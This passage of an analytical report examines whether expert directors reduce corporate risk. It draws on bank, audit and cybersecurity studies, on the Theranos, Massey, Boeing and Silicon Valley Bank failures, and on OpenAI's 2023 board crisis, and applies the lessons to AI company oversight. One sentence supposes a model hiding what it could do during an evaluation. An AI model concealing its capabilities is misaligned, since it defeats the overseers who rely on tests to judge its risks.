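This is better evidence about cause than the other bank studies offer, but it answers a narrower question. Balasubramanyan and colleagues could observe whether a committee existed, had an independent chair and met every quarter, but they could not objectively judge from the published biographies whether any member was a real expert in risk management. Some banks may have met the requirement with a director who had the right job title but little relevant knowledge.

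The results are compatible with Ellul and Yerramilli's. By their broader definition, every bank in their sample had a chief risk officer by 2008, so they measured differences in the officer's strength rather than the effect of having one. A bank that creates the position because the law requires it can still keep it weak. Banks did use the word "risk" more often in their annual reports, from an average of 170 times in those for 2005 to 322 times in those for 2015.

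What a board does about risk may matter more than whether it has a committee. *Risk governance*, a study of American bank holding companies, found that banks whose boards adopted formal risk appetite practices performed better and had lower tail risk. This is only an association, and well-run banks may be more likely to adopt such practices.

### Accounting experts and misstated accounts

Financial expertise has a better record on audit committees, which oversee a company's accounts. *Inexpert Supervision*, a study of how boards oversee cybersecurity, cites nine earlier papers that link directors' financial expertise to better financial reporting. Minton and colleagues cite one of those papers for its finding that companies with more financial expertise on their boards had fewer restatements (corrections to published accounts).

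Experts do different work on an audit committee than on a bank's board. Accounting rules define a correct figure fairly precisely and an outside auditor checks it, so an accounting expert on the committee mainly has to recognize when a figure is wrong. A bank director judging a risky investment has to decide how much risk is worth taking, which expertise doesn't settle.

Companies with honest accounts may also find it easier to recruit experts. *Inexpert Supervision* describes earlier research in which directors with accounting expertise said they vetted boards before joining and chose ones whose executives were willing to accept oversight. Such companies would probably have had fewer restatements anyway. But a capable expert may also uncover old errors, which would cause more restatements at first and bias the results in the other direction.

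The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made financial experts standard on audit committees, and regulators defined the term. The Dodd-Frank Act required a risk expert without defining one. *Inexpert Supervision* examined the filings of 1,000 randomly selected American companies and found that all of them disclosed a financial expert, so an outsider learns almost nothing about a company from knowing that it has one.

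### Cybersecurity experts and the 2023 disclosure rule

Fewer than 15% of the same 1,000 companies disclosed a director with cybersecurity expertise. The true share may be higher, because companies don't have to disclose such expertise. In 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, proposed requiring them to, much as it does for financial experts. The proposal was controversial, and the SEC dropped it from the final rule in 2023, though the rule does require companies to describe how their boards oversee cyber risk.

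*Inexpert Supervision* draws on interviews with 20 directors, some with cybersecurity expertise and some without, and 18 executives and consultants who advise boards on the subject. Directors without expertise took the risk seriously and followed the recommended procedures, receiving reports and questioning the chief information security officer. But they often asked superficial questions such as "How are we doing?", or asked whether an attack in the news could happen to them.

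Many of the directors without cybersecurity expertise relied on the security chief, whom they were meant to supervise, to teach them about the subject and how to oversee it. These directors worried less than the experts did about executives filtering bad news out of reports, and were less able to tell when it happened. *The Gap Between Cybersecurity Oversight and Boardroom Expertise* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) describes the result as symbolic oversight by well-intentioned people.

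The interviews are useful evidence about how oversight fails, but they don't show that companies with expert directors have fewer breaches. Experts also have a professional interest in believing that boards need experts. Still, some of the security executives admitted that self-serving reports were a problem, and their admission is harder to dismiss because they write those reports.

### Why more reported breaches may be good news

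Researchers can only count the data breaches that companies notice and report. Suppose a company without an expert director suffers ten breaches and notices three, while a company with an expert director suffers six and notices five. If both report every breach they notice, researchers will count more breaches at the second company even though it is safer.

Some research suggests that boards can affect how well companies detect data breaches. *Identifying Data Breaches Timely* (Xu, Liu and Li, 2023) found that companies with a technology committee on the board identified breaches faster, although the researchers had yet to rule out other explanations. *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches* (Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues, 2016) proposed that companies create these committees partly to signal that they can detect and respond to breaches.

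Breaches can also change a board's duties. According to a summary of one study, the American Accounting Association's *Cybersecurity Breaches and the Role of Information Technology Governance in Audit Committee Charters*, companies that had suffered a breach were more likely to write IT oversight into their audit committee's duties. Comparing those companies with others could therefore make it look as if oversight causes breaches.

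Frank's dissertation, *Board technology expertise and data breaches*, used 70,606 annual observations of companies from 2004 to 2021, which included 1,080 breaches. In a simple comparison, most kinds of board expertise and most specialist committees were associated with more breaches. Frank's explanation is that companies often strengthen their boards after an incident. After controlling for each company's permanent characteristics, she found that breaches were less likely when a company had a cybersecurity committee.

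The conference paper *Corporate Cybersecurity Governance* reports more favorable results for expert directors. It measured the share of directors with a degree in information technology (IT) at American listed companies from 2010 to 2021. Companies with a larger share had fewer breaches, especially ones that exploit human error, such as phishing, in which attackers trick employees into revealing passwords. Their breaches also exposed fewer records and cost less. If expert directors only improved detection, these companies should have reported more breaches, not fewer.

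The paper also found that companies added IT experts after an attack and then had fewer breaches. It treats this as learning, but breaches would probably have fallen after an unusually bad year anyway. Its instrumental variable is also questionable because it relies on the local supply of IT experts after American states passed laws requiring companies to disclose breaches. A valid instrument would affect reported breaches only through who sits on the board, but those laws could change the number reported directly.

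It is unclear how expert directors achieve this. Boards with more of them didn't spend more on IT, although the experts seemed to make more difference where the company already spent enough. The paper credits them with a stronger security culture, which it measured by how much attention annual reports gave to cybersecurity. But a company's annual report is a poor guide to its culture. Banks wrote much more about risk after 2010, yet their new committees didn't make them measurably safer.

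How much a board's expertise reduces risk may also depend on management's expertise. Li, Krause and Withers (2026), in *The Influence of CEO and Board Information Technology Expertise*, studied Fortune 500 companies from 2009 to 2018. Chief executives with experience of running IT reduced the likelihood of a breach more at larger companies than at smaller ones, as did directors with ties to technology companies. Each also had a stronger effect when the company had the other. Expert directors may achieve more when the chief executive understands their advice.

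### How convincing is each finding?

Selection affects all of these studies, but some deal with it better than others. Adjusting for a company's size and profits removes only the differences that a researcher can measure. Comparing a company with itself over time also removes the effect of its lasting habits, but not the effect of changes such as a new chief executive who replaces half the board and tightens security in the same year.

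Bhattarai, Serfling and Woidtke (2024), in *Unveiling the Role of Director-Specific Quality in Creating Firm Value*, combine evidence from directors' deaths with evidence from directors who serve on several boards. If companies tend to become more valuable than usual whenever a particular director is on the board, the director may be responsible for some of the increase. The paper estimates that such differences between directors account for 10% of the variation in company value, compared with 52% for lasting differences between companies.

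Bhattarai and colleagues then tested their measure on events that companies didn't plan. Companies' decisions and results tended to worsen after a highly rated director died. When Covid cases rose in 2020, share prices fell less at companies whose boards had scored well before the pandemic. Directors' ratings were more closely related to qualities such as adaptability and honesty, which the researchers inferred from the wording of biographies, than to elite degrees or management experience. A list of credentials may therefore leave out much of what makes a director effective. But the researchers measured value to shareholders, and a director who is good at raising it may not be good at preventing harm to other people.

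| Study | What it tests | How it deals with selection | Strength as evidence of cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minton and colleagues | Financial experts and bank risk | Adjusts for measurable differences | Weak |
| Ellul and Yerramilli | Strong risk management and bank losses | Compares banks with themselves; uses an instrument | Moderate |
| Balasubramanyan and colleagues | Required risk committees and officers | Uses a legal requirement | Fairly strong, but not about expertise itself |
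| *Inexpert Supervision* | How experts and others oversee security | None, since it relies on interviews | Weak on results, good on how oversight works |
| Frank | Cybersecurity committees and breaches | Compares companies with themselves | Weak to moderate |
| *Corporate Cybersecurity Governance* | Directors with IT degrees and breaches | Uses a questionable instrument | Weak to moderate |
| Bhattarai and colleagues | Individual directors and company value | Follows directors across boards; uses deaths and the pandemic | Moderate, but not about safety |

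### What carries over to AI companies

The interviews about cybersecurity are probably the most relevant to AI, because AI safety is also technical, new and unfamiliar to most directors. If an outside director at Anthropic wants to know whether a test result is alarming, the only board member to ask who has been a researcher in the field is Dario Amodei, the chief executive whose decisions the board is supposed to check. He may explain the result fairly, but directors who learn the subject from management will find it hard to notice what management leaves out, so independent technical advisers would help.

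OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is in a better position because Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano can read the tests themselves. They should be harder to satisfy with a softened summary. The bank studies also suggest that expertise is more useful on a risk committee than on the full board, and all three of OpenAI's specialists sit on the SSC.

Directors of AI companies share only some of the incentives of bank directors. As with a bank whose deposits are insured, outsiders would bear much of the loss from a disaster at an AI company, so a director who understood the technology and cared only about shareholders might favor a risky launch. But on safety questions, OpenAI's commitments require its directors to ignore shareholders' returns, and Anthropic's directors must weigh its public purpose as well as profits. These rules weaken the main reason expertise might increase risk, provided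 directors follow them when a delay would be expensive.

An expert's profession also influences their goals. The banks' risk officers wanted the best return for a given amount of risk, and many AI researchers similarly want to make models both safer and more capable. Christiano's public warnings suggest that his first priority is preventing a catastrophe. To judge other appointees' priorities, an outsider would have to look at how they handled conflicts between safety and progress in earlier jobs, because AI experts can have opposite priorities.

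Appointing well-known experts to a committee could make an AI company less safe if staff expect the committee to catch any mistake and so test models less thoroughly, as may have happened on the banks' trading desks. A company could check for this by tracking whether teams report fewer problems themselves after a well-known expert arrives. It could also make sure that the head of its safety team is senior enough to overrule a product manager, since Ellul and Yerramilli's results depended partly on the risk officer's standing.

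Studies of data breaches are only partly relevant to Paul Nakasone at OpenAI, because most of those breaches involved ordinary criminals and customer records, not foreign intelligence services trying to steal a model. His military career also differs from the expertise the studies measured, which was mostly a degree in IT or a job at a technology company. Neither these studies nor those of banks show whether experience with physical hazards, such as Vas Narasimhan's in drug development, carries over to AI.

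The success of accounting experts is harder to reproduce in AI safety because accounting experts can rely on detailed rules, outside audits and a recognized way to correct mistakes. Two capable AI safety researchers can look at the same evaluation and disagree about whether the model was hiding what it could do. As testing standards improve, an expert director's task should become more like an auditor's, and expertise may then reduce risk more reliably.

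There are too few AI companies for researchers to simply repeat these studies on them. In Frank's data, a company had about a 1.5% chance of a recorded breach in any year. If an expert director halved that rate, ten companies with such a director would together avoid one breach about every 13 years. Catastrophes should be rarer still, so evidence about directors at OpenAI or Anthropic will have to come mostly from individual decisions.

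## Why did distinguished boards miss disasters?

Theranos, Massey Energy, Boeing and Silicon Valley Bank all had eminent or well-qualified directors when they failed. Court rulings and official inquiries describe what those directors heard and what they could do about it, which statistical studies of boards can't measure. Theranos's directors had almost no power over its founder. The other three boards could have stepped in, but either didn't learn of the hazard or accepted management's account of it.

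### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and claimed that its machines could run hundreds of medical tests on a few drops of blood. By 2014 its directors included two former secretaries of state (George Shultz and Henry Kissinger), a former defense secretary, a retired admiral, and a retired Marine general, James Mattis. The board also included Bill Frist, a former senator and transplant surgeon, and William Foege, who had run the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. None of the outside directors had made a career in laboratory testing.

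The SEC charged Holmes in 2018 with misleading investors who had put in more than $700 million. It alleged that Theranos could perform only about 12 of its tests on its own analyzer and ran the rest on other manufacturers' machines. Mattis testified at Holmes's trial that he hadn't known about those machines. Shultz's grandson Tyler, who worked at Theranos, told him in 2014 that the company's quality checks were unsound, but Shultz believed Holmes.

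Even a suspicious board could have done little by then. John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed the company, writes in *Bad Blood* (2018) that in December 2013 Holmes gave each of her own shares 100 votes, which left her with more than 99% of the votes. Shultz later testified that the directors never voted on anything because voting would have been pointless.

In 2008, according to Carreyrou, an earlier and less famous board decided to remove Holmes as chief executive, but she talked the directors out of it at the same meeting. Avie Tevanian, a former head of software at Apple, had already left the board after questioning the product's repeated delays. When skeptics leave and the founder helps choose their successors, the board gradually fills with people who trust the founder. Its later members may have more impressive credentials but be less likely to object.

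### Massey Energy

The coal company Massey Energy had directors who knew about mines, but on April 5, 2010, an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. It was the worst American mining disaster in 40 years. Bobby Inman, the lead independent director, was a retired admiral who had run the National Security Agency, as OpenAI director Paul Nakasone later did. Inman's intelligence career had little to do with mine safety, but some other directors had more relevant experience. According to Massey Energy's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2010), the chair of the board's safety committee had run two coal companies. Another member, Stanley Suboleski, had a doctorate in mining engineering and had served on the federal commission that reviews mine safety disputes.

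The committee was less independent than it might have been. It included every director except Don Blankenship, the chair and chief executive, counting Inman, who belonged because of his position. One member was Massey's president, who worked for Blankenship. The board classified Suboleski as independent, although he was a former Massey executive and still did paid consulting for the company. The proxy statement credited an accountant on the committee with "extensive safety and public policy expertise", citing his seats on the boards of an art museum, a crime prevention group and a chamber of commerce.

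The directors had plenty of warning. A fire at Massey's Aracoma mine killed two miners in 2006, and the subsidiary that ran the mine later pleaded guilty to ten criminal charges. In 2008 Massey settled a shareholder lawsuit by agreeing to have its safety committee report to the board every quarter on compliance with mine safety law. *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation* (Strine, 2011) found that safety citations had still risen every year from 2005 to 2009, when they reached 10,653. The judge's findings were preliminary, and no trial ever tested them.

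Massey's independent directors said that citations were rising because the federal regulator, the Mine Safety and Health Administration, had stepped up enforcement across the industry, and that some measures of safety were improving. Both points had some basis. Inspectors spent nearly twice as many hours at Upper Big Branch in 2009 as in 2007, and Massey's violations per day of inspection were close to the industry average. But inspectors also ordered miners out of parts of Upper Big Branch 48 times in 2009 over repeated serious violations, nearly 19 times the national rate. More frequent inspections can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

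The board preferred to measure safety by the rate of injuries that kept miners off work. Massey Energy's *Definitive Additional Materials*, published in its defense after the explosion, emphasized that the company had beaten the industry average for time lost to accidents in 17 of the previous 19 years. This rate counts a broken ankle but not a month of bad ventilation in which nobody is hurt. An inquiry into a 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery had already warned that BP mistook falling injury rates for evidence that its refineries were safe from explosions.

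Massey also used the injury rate to set Blankenship's pay. He would receive the maximum annual safety bonus, $225,000, if the rate fell by 2%, and it fell by 13.9% in 2009. CtW Investment Group's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2010), a letter urging shareholders to vote against three directors, pointed out that he received the maximum in a year of record violations. CtW worked with union pension funds and opposed the board, but the bonus figures are specific and easy to check.

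The Governor's Independent Investigation Panel, which reported in May 2011, blamed the explosion on poor ventilation, too little rock dust (crushed limestone that stops coal dust from igniting) and badly maintained equipment. In the seven months before the explosion, managers asked regulators to approve more than 40 changes to the mine's ventilation plan. When miners complained about the air, senior managers told them not to worry, and the directors may never have heard the complaints.

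The directors knew Blankenship's attitude to regulators, and Inman shared much of it. Both men thought that the regulator favored the unions and was singling out Massey's non-union mines. Each new citation therefore looked like evidence of bias, and the board discounted its main external warning. Two directors from a hedge fund had understood the problem well enough from the boardroom, despite having no special expertise in mining, but they were outvoted. They resigned in 2007 with a letter criticizing the board's "unwillingness to confront" poor risk management.

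Blankenship dominated the company but did not control its votes, and independent directors held a majority on the board. After the explosion, they began to act without him. In autumn 2010, Inman spoke to a potential buyer without Blankenship's knowledge, and the independent directors set up a committee that excluded Blankenship to consider a sale. Blankenship left that December. Strine found that before the disaster the board had aimed none of its safety measures at Blankenship or other top managers.

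### Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. Boeing's directors included a former White House chief of staff and Edmund Giambastiani, a retired admiral and nuclear submariner who had been on the board since 2009. David Calhoun, the lead director, had run General Electric's aircraft engine business.

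Shareholders sued, and Judge Morgan Zurn let their main claims proceed in September 2021. At that stage a court accepts the plaintiffs' well-supported allegations as true. The shareholders alleged that no committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety, that the board didn't discuss the subject regularly and heard about it mainly when management chose to raise it, and that there was no established way for employees' safety complaints to reach the directors. According to JD Supra, the ruling also referred to allegations that the directors had focused on rapid production rather than safety.

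After the first crash, the directors waited more than three weeks for a conference call about it, and attendance was optional. Management told them the aircraft was safe. The second crash happened less than four months after the call.

Boeing then set up a temporary safety committee under Giambastiani in April 2019 and made it permanent that August. He had experience of dangerous machinery and had been on the board for about ten years, but the board had lacked a committee with the job of asking about safety and a right to regular answers.

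In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off a 737 MAX shortly after take-off. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing when the aircraft left the factory. It blamed Boeing's training, guidance and oversight of factory workers. A group of experts convened by the aviation regulator found that senior managers and other employees saw the company's safety culture differently.

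The door-plug failure counts against the committee, because it had had more than four years to ask how the factory recorded unfinished work. The committee may still have helped to prevent other failures. It couldn't inspect individual bolts, but it could have asked, for example, for a regular count of jobs done without the required paperwork.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds while interest rates were low. When rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. Most of the deposits exceeded the insurance limit, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. They withdrew $42 billion on March 9, 2023, and California's regulator took over the bank the next day.

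The bank's outside directors came mostly from technology, venture capital and general business, though they included a former Treasury official. A former head of investment banking at Barclays joined in September 2022, after most of the damage was done. Given the earlier studies of the 2008 crisis, more bankers would not necessarily have made the bank safer. The directors also didn't need much specialist knowledge to see this risk, since basic finance textbooks explain that bond prices fall when interest rates rise.

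The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that the board and management had failed to manage the bank's risks. It found that management hadn't given the full board adequate information and that the board hadn't held management to account. The chief risk officer stopped doing the job in April 2022, and a successor didn't arrive until late December, about eight months later. The Independent put the gap at roughly a year. It also reported that executives' pay included no incentives for managing risk.

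In 2022 the bank's models showed that rising rates could hurt the bank by more than its own limits allowed. Managers responded by changing an assumption about how long customers would leave their deposits in place, which lowered the reported risk even though the bank's bonds had not changed. A director who saw only the new figure would have thought that the problem had shrunk. To catch this, the board needed to know that the assumption had changed, who had changed it and what the figure would have been under the old one. Because the risk office was vacant, it was less likely that anyone would explain this to the directors.

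### The duty of oversight

Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. Directors can be liable under the leading case, *Caremark* (1996), if they made no real attempt to set up a system that brings them information about risks, or if they set one up and then deliberately ignored it. In either situation, shareholders must prove that the directors knew they were failing in their duty, not just that they were very careless.

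For years the courts dismissed most of these claims early. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made them more credible. The ice cream maker Blue Bell had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its managers had received positive tests for the bacteria, but the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for discussing it. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed, in an opinion by Strine, who was by then chief justice. Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight* explains that food safety was "mission critical" for Blue Bell, so the board had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it. Following the regulator's routine rules did not count as oversight by the board.

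Zurn applied the same reasoning to aircraft safety at Boeing. In *Boeing*, Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021) place her decision in a series of cases that followed a "corporate trauma" over product safety. So courts now expect a board to have its own way of learning about the hazard that could ruin the company, but they don't require directors to be experts or to reach the right decision.

The rulings also encourage boards to keep better records. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) advises directors to document their safety work in a form they can show to shareholders who demand the company's records. Good minutes help outsiders, but they can make weak oversight look thorough. Massey's committee, for example, had a charter, quarterly meetings and a long list of duties. Strine wrote that directors of a company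 with repeated convictions and violations could not take comfort in the mere appearance of compliance work, at least when asking a court to dismiss a case early.

Directors rarely pay anything themselves. In 2011 Strine thought the claims against Massey's board would probably survive a motion to dismiss, but he listed many obstacles to winning. Massey's charter shielded directors from paying damages for carelessness, so the shareholders had to prove that each director had a guilty state of mind. This is hard to prove for independent directors, who gain little personally from illegal profits. If the shareholders did prove it, the directors' insurers might refuse to pay, and few directors could cover the loss themselves.

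No court decided the question. The claims belonged to Massey, and when a rival bought the company in 2011, the shareholders lost the right to pursue them. A judge dismissed the case for that reason in 2017, as Potter Anderson's *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative and Class Action Litig* (2017) explains. In a criminal case, a jury convicted Blankenship in 2015 of conspiring to violate mine safety standards. Boeing's case ended in a settlement of $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to the company.

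The duty is also weaker when a company takes risks within the law, which matters for AI. Directors may not knowingly let a company profit from illegal acts, but courts are much more reluctant to punish them for lawful business risks that turn out badly. In 2009, a Delaware judge dismissed most of a case against Citigroup's directors over the bank's losses on subprime mortgages. Silicon Valley Bank's bet on interest rates looks similar. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which took over the failed bank, sued 11 of its former directors in 2025, but under different rules, for negligence and other breaches of duty.

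An AI company's directors would therefore be more exposed to liability if they ignored repeated breaches of a safety law than if they approved a legal but reckless launch. As California and the European Union add legal requirements for frontier models, more of the directors' safety work should fall under the duty. A court would probably also treat model safety as mission critical for a company that sells little besides its models. Even then, the remedy compensates the company for its losses and does nothing directly for the people a model harms.

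### Filters, founders and friends

The table gives a judgment of how much each common explanation contributed at the four companies.

| Explanation | Theranos | Massey | Boeing | Silicon Valley Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management filtered what the board learned | Strong | Partial | Strong | Strong |
| One person dominated | Strong, through votes | Strong, through personality | Weak | Weak |
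| Directors knew the wrong field | Strong | Weak | Partial | Partial |
| Directors spent too little time | Unclear | Weak | Partial | Weak |
| Directors deferred to people they respected | Strong | Strong | Unclear | Unclear |

Filtered information is the most widespread problem, and it doesn't require anyone to lie. Holmes deceived people, but Boeing's managers mostly had no obligation to bring safety data to the board, and Silicon Valley Bank's managers reported a number based on a more favorable assumption. In an earlier incident at Massey, managers at the Aracoma mine reported that everything was fine, but a troubleshooter Blankenship sent to check told him it wasn't. Six days after the troubleshooter's memo, the fire killed two miners. A board can also send its own inspectors into the company, but it needs a budget and the right to do so without asking the chief executive.

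Lack of expertise explains less about these failures than their reputation suggests. It was decisive at Theranos, where a specialist in blood testing would have asked to compare the machine's results with a standard laboratory's. But Massey's safety committee included a mining engineer and a former coal executive, and the company still had the second-deadliest accident of the four, after Boeing's. Both men had spent their careers in the industry whose habits they were supposed to question, and that familiarity may have made a steady flow of violations seem normal.

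Lack of time also seems a weak explanation in most of these cases. Inman had not sat on any other public company's board in the previous five years. Silicon Valley Bank's risk committee met 18 times in 2022, up from 7 the year before. Meeting more often doesn't help much if managers choose what the directors see.

Deference is harder to document, because directors seldom record that they held back questions out of politeness. The clearest example is Shultz, who sided with Holmes over his own grandson. Inman's deference was more principled. He had come to believe during his military career that an organization should not change its leader in the middle of a crisis, so he publicly supported Blankenship for months after the explosion. That rule may work well in a navy, but at Massey it meant that the person most responsible for the company's attitude to safety also led its response to the disaster.

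Specialist regulators failed too. Federal inspectors had a legal right to enter Massey's mines at any time, and they wrote 515 citations and orders at Upper Big Branch in 2009. Yet they never cited the mine for a "flagrant" violation, which carried fines of up to $220,000, and they had never used their power to place any mine under stricter treatment for a pattern of violations. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that supervision hadn't kept up with the bank's growing risks. These regulators were full-time experts, and at Massey they already had the facts and the power to act, so putting more experts on the board would not necessarily have been enough.

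These differences matter when comparing AI companies with the four cases. Mark Zuckerberg, a founder who controls the votes at Meta, resembles Holmes in power, though not in conduct. Nakasone's background suits OpenAI's security risks better than Inman's suited Massey's mines. But it wouldn't stop him from adopting management's view of an outside critic, which was Inman's more serious mistake.

### The disasters that didn't happen

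The four companies are famous because they failed, so they may make distinguished boards look worse than they are. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 hazardous companies have distinguished boards, and that such boards halve the risk of a disaster over ten years, from 2% to 1%. On average, there will be 4 disasters at the companies with distinguished boards and 12 at the other 600. A writer who describes only those 4 could persuade readers that distinguished directors are useless, even though they prevented another 4.

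The citations at Upper Big Branch look like clearer warnings in hindsight than they were at the time. CtW noted that three of Massey's other mines had more citations for significant violations, and those mines didn't explode. A director reading the figures in March 2010 could not have known which mine was in most danger. It is fairer to judge directors on whether they recognized that the company as a whole was taking large risks, which they could have known at the time.

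Any one of these cases refutes the claim that eminent or expert directors are enough to prevent a disaster. The cases also show how oversight can break down, but we can't tell from them how often that happens or whether ordinary boards do better.

Disasters that boards averted are much harder to document than those they missed. When a director persuades a chief executive to delay a product, the record is at most a line in confidential minutes, and nobody can be sure what would have happened otherwise. The best records come from clinical trials, where committees of outside experts watch for harm during the trial. Although these committees are not company boards, they do the job a safety committee is supposed to do.

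In 2006 the drug company Pfizer was testing torcetrapib, which raises "good" cholesterol, on about 15,000 people. Pfizer had spent around $800 million on the drug, and on November 30 its chief executive promoted it to investors as one of the most important drugs of its generation. Two days later, the trial's monitoring committee told the company that 82 patients taking torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the equally large group that wasn't taking it. If the drug had no effect on deaths, a gap that wide would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The committee recommended stopping the trial, and Pfizer did so the same day. The company's market value fell by about $21 billion when trading resumed.

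The committee's members were experts, as was the engineer on Massey's safety committee, but they had several advantages that he lacked. They saw the deaths in each group directly, and Pfizer's managers could not soften the figures because they did not know which patients were taking the drug. The members had agreed beforehand how large a difference would justify stopping the trial. They had one narrow job and no responsibility for Pfizer's profits. The committee could only make a recommendation, but Pfizer could hardly have ignored it, because continuing would have meant knowingly giving patients a drug that appeared to be killing them.

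Torcetrapib was also an easier case than most. Deaths are simple to count, a comparison group showed what would have happened without the drug, and the harm appeared during the test. An AI company's safety committee may have to act on signs that a model could cause a catastrophe before anyone has been hurt and without a comparison group. The committee can still copy much of the arrangement by getting results directly from the testers and agreeing in advance which results would stop a launch.

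## What did OpenAI's 2023 crisis show about directors who put safety first?

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four were leaving the board. One explanation is that directors who cared about safety used their power, and the company's staff and backers overruled them. Another is that the directors had stopped trusting Altman, had no specific safety finding against him, and handled the dismissal badly.

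Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit in which former directors testified under oath. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018, accused it of abandoning its charitable purpose. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026 and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. The case was about OpenAI's obligations as a charity, so the outcome doesn't settle whether the board was right to fire Altman.

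### The six directors

In 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit governed the whole organization, including the business. Three directors worked for OpenAI, and the other three held no equity in it. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. Formally, any four directors could dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's approval.

| Director | Background | After the crisis |
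|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | AI policy researcher at Georgetown University | Left the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Left the board |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founder | Left the board, and the company in 2024 |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Stayed |
| Greg Brockman | OpenAI's president and chair of the board | Returned to the company but not the board |
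| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | Returned at once, and to the board in March 2024 |

Sutskever had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. He waited until several directors had left and most of those remaining were "not obviously friendly with Sam."

The smaller board struggled to agree on new members. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) includes extracts from the former directors' depositions. The board had considered adding four AI safety researchers, including Paul Christiano. Toner testified that Altman mostly proposed people from commercial startups and contributed to a deadlock. The three outside directors alone could only have tied with the three insiders, but Sutskever's vote gave them a majority against Altman.

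### Why they stopped trusting Altman

A lawyer put six incidents to McCauley, and she agreed that each had counted against Altman:

- He dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He told directors that an internal safety board had approved three enhancements to the GPT-4 model.
- He didn't tell them that a test of GPT-4 in India had gone ahead without a safety review.
- He didn't tell them before OpenAI released ChatGPT.
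- He claimed that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board.
- He claimed that OpenAI's lawyers had said a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, didn't need a safety review.

Four of the six concern how OpenAI released its models. In each, the complaint was that Altman had withheld or misstated something, not that the model was dangerous.

Altman rejects the charge of dishonesty and told the court that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). GeekWire found in the court documents that Toner and McCauley had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Altman described ChatGPT as a research preview of existing technology and said the board had discussed a chat product for months, but he conceded that he probably hadn't emailed the directors about the release.

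The dispute over Toner began with *Decoding Intentions*, a brief on costly signals that she co-wrote and CSET published in October 2023. Sutskever remembered it as praising Anthropic, and he testified that publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. At one point he supported removing her. Altman had a reasonable complaint, since executives may confide less in a director who publicly compares their company with a rival. But according to Field and Lopatto (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, he also told Sutskever that another director wanted Toner to resign, and that director denied ever saying so. The paper is a poor explanation for Altman's dismissal, because Sutskever disliked it and still voted with Toner a month later.

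### Five days in November

The outside directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying." He used a disappearing email and didn't copy in Altman, who he thought would find a way to end the discussions. On November 16 the four directors signed the dismissal. That night they told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would be interim chief executive.

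The directors told Altman he was fired at noon on Friday, November 17. Murati had told Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes earlier. OpenAI (2023) said publicly that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. The board also removed Brockman as chair, and he and the head of research quit that evening.

By Saturday night Microsoft had the papers ready for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Microsoft estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion. Meanwhile, OpenAI's directors talked to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea and recalled that Toner was the most supportive. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

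OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that its destruction would go against its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. A charity that exists to benefit humanity could in principle reach that conclusion, but that argument was unlikely to persuade people whose jobs and savings depended on the company.

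On Sunday the board stood by its decision and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, then announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman. Field (2026) reported in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that more than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to join Altman at Microsoft. Murati signed first, and Sutskever, who also signed, later testified that he had wanted to save OpenAI from destruction. Mathews (2023) reported in *OpenAI’s venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* that venture capital firms that feared their stakes would become worthless were also considering legal action.

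On Tuesday night OpenAI announced that Altman would return. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo.

### The outside review

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. It interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024, which said that Altman's dismissal followed a breakdown in trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. According to the summary, the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." The summary also said that the directors had moved quickly, without warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond.

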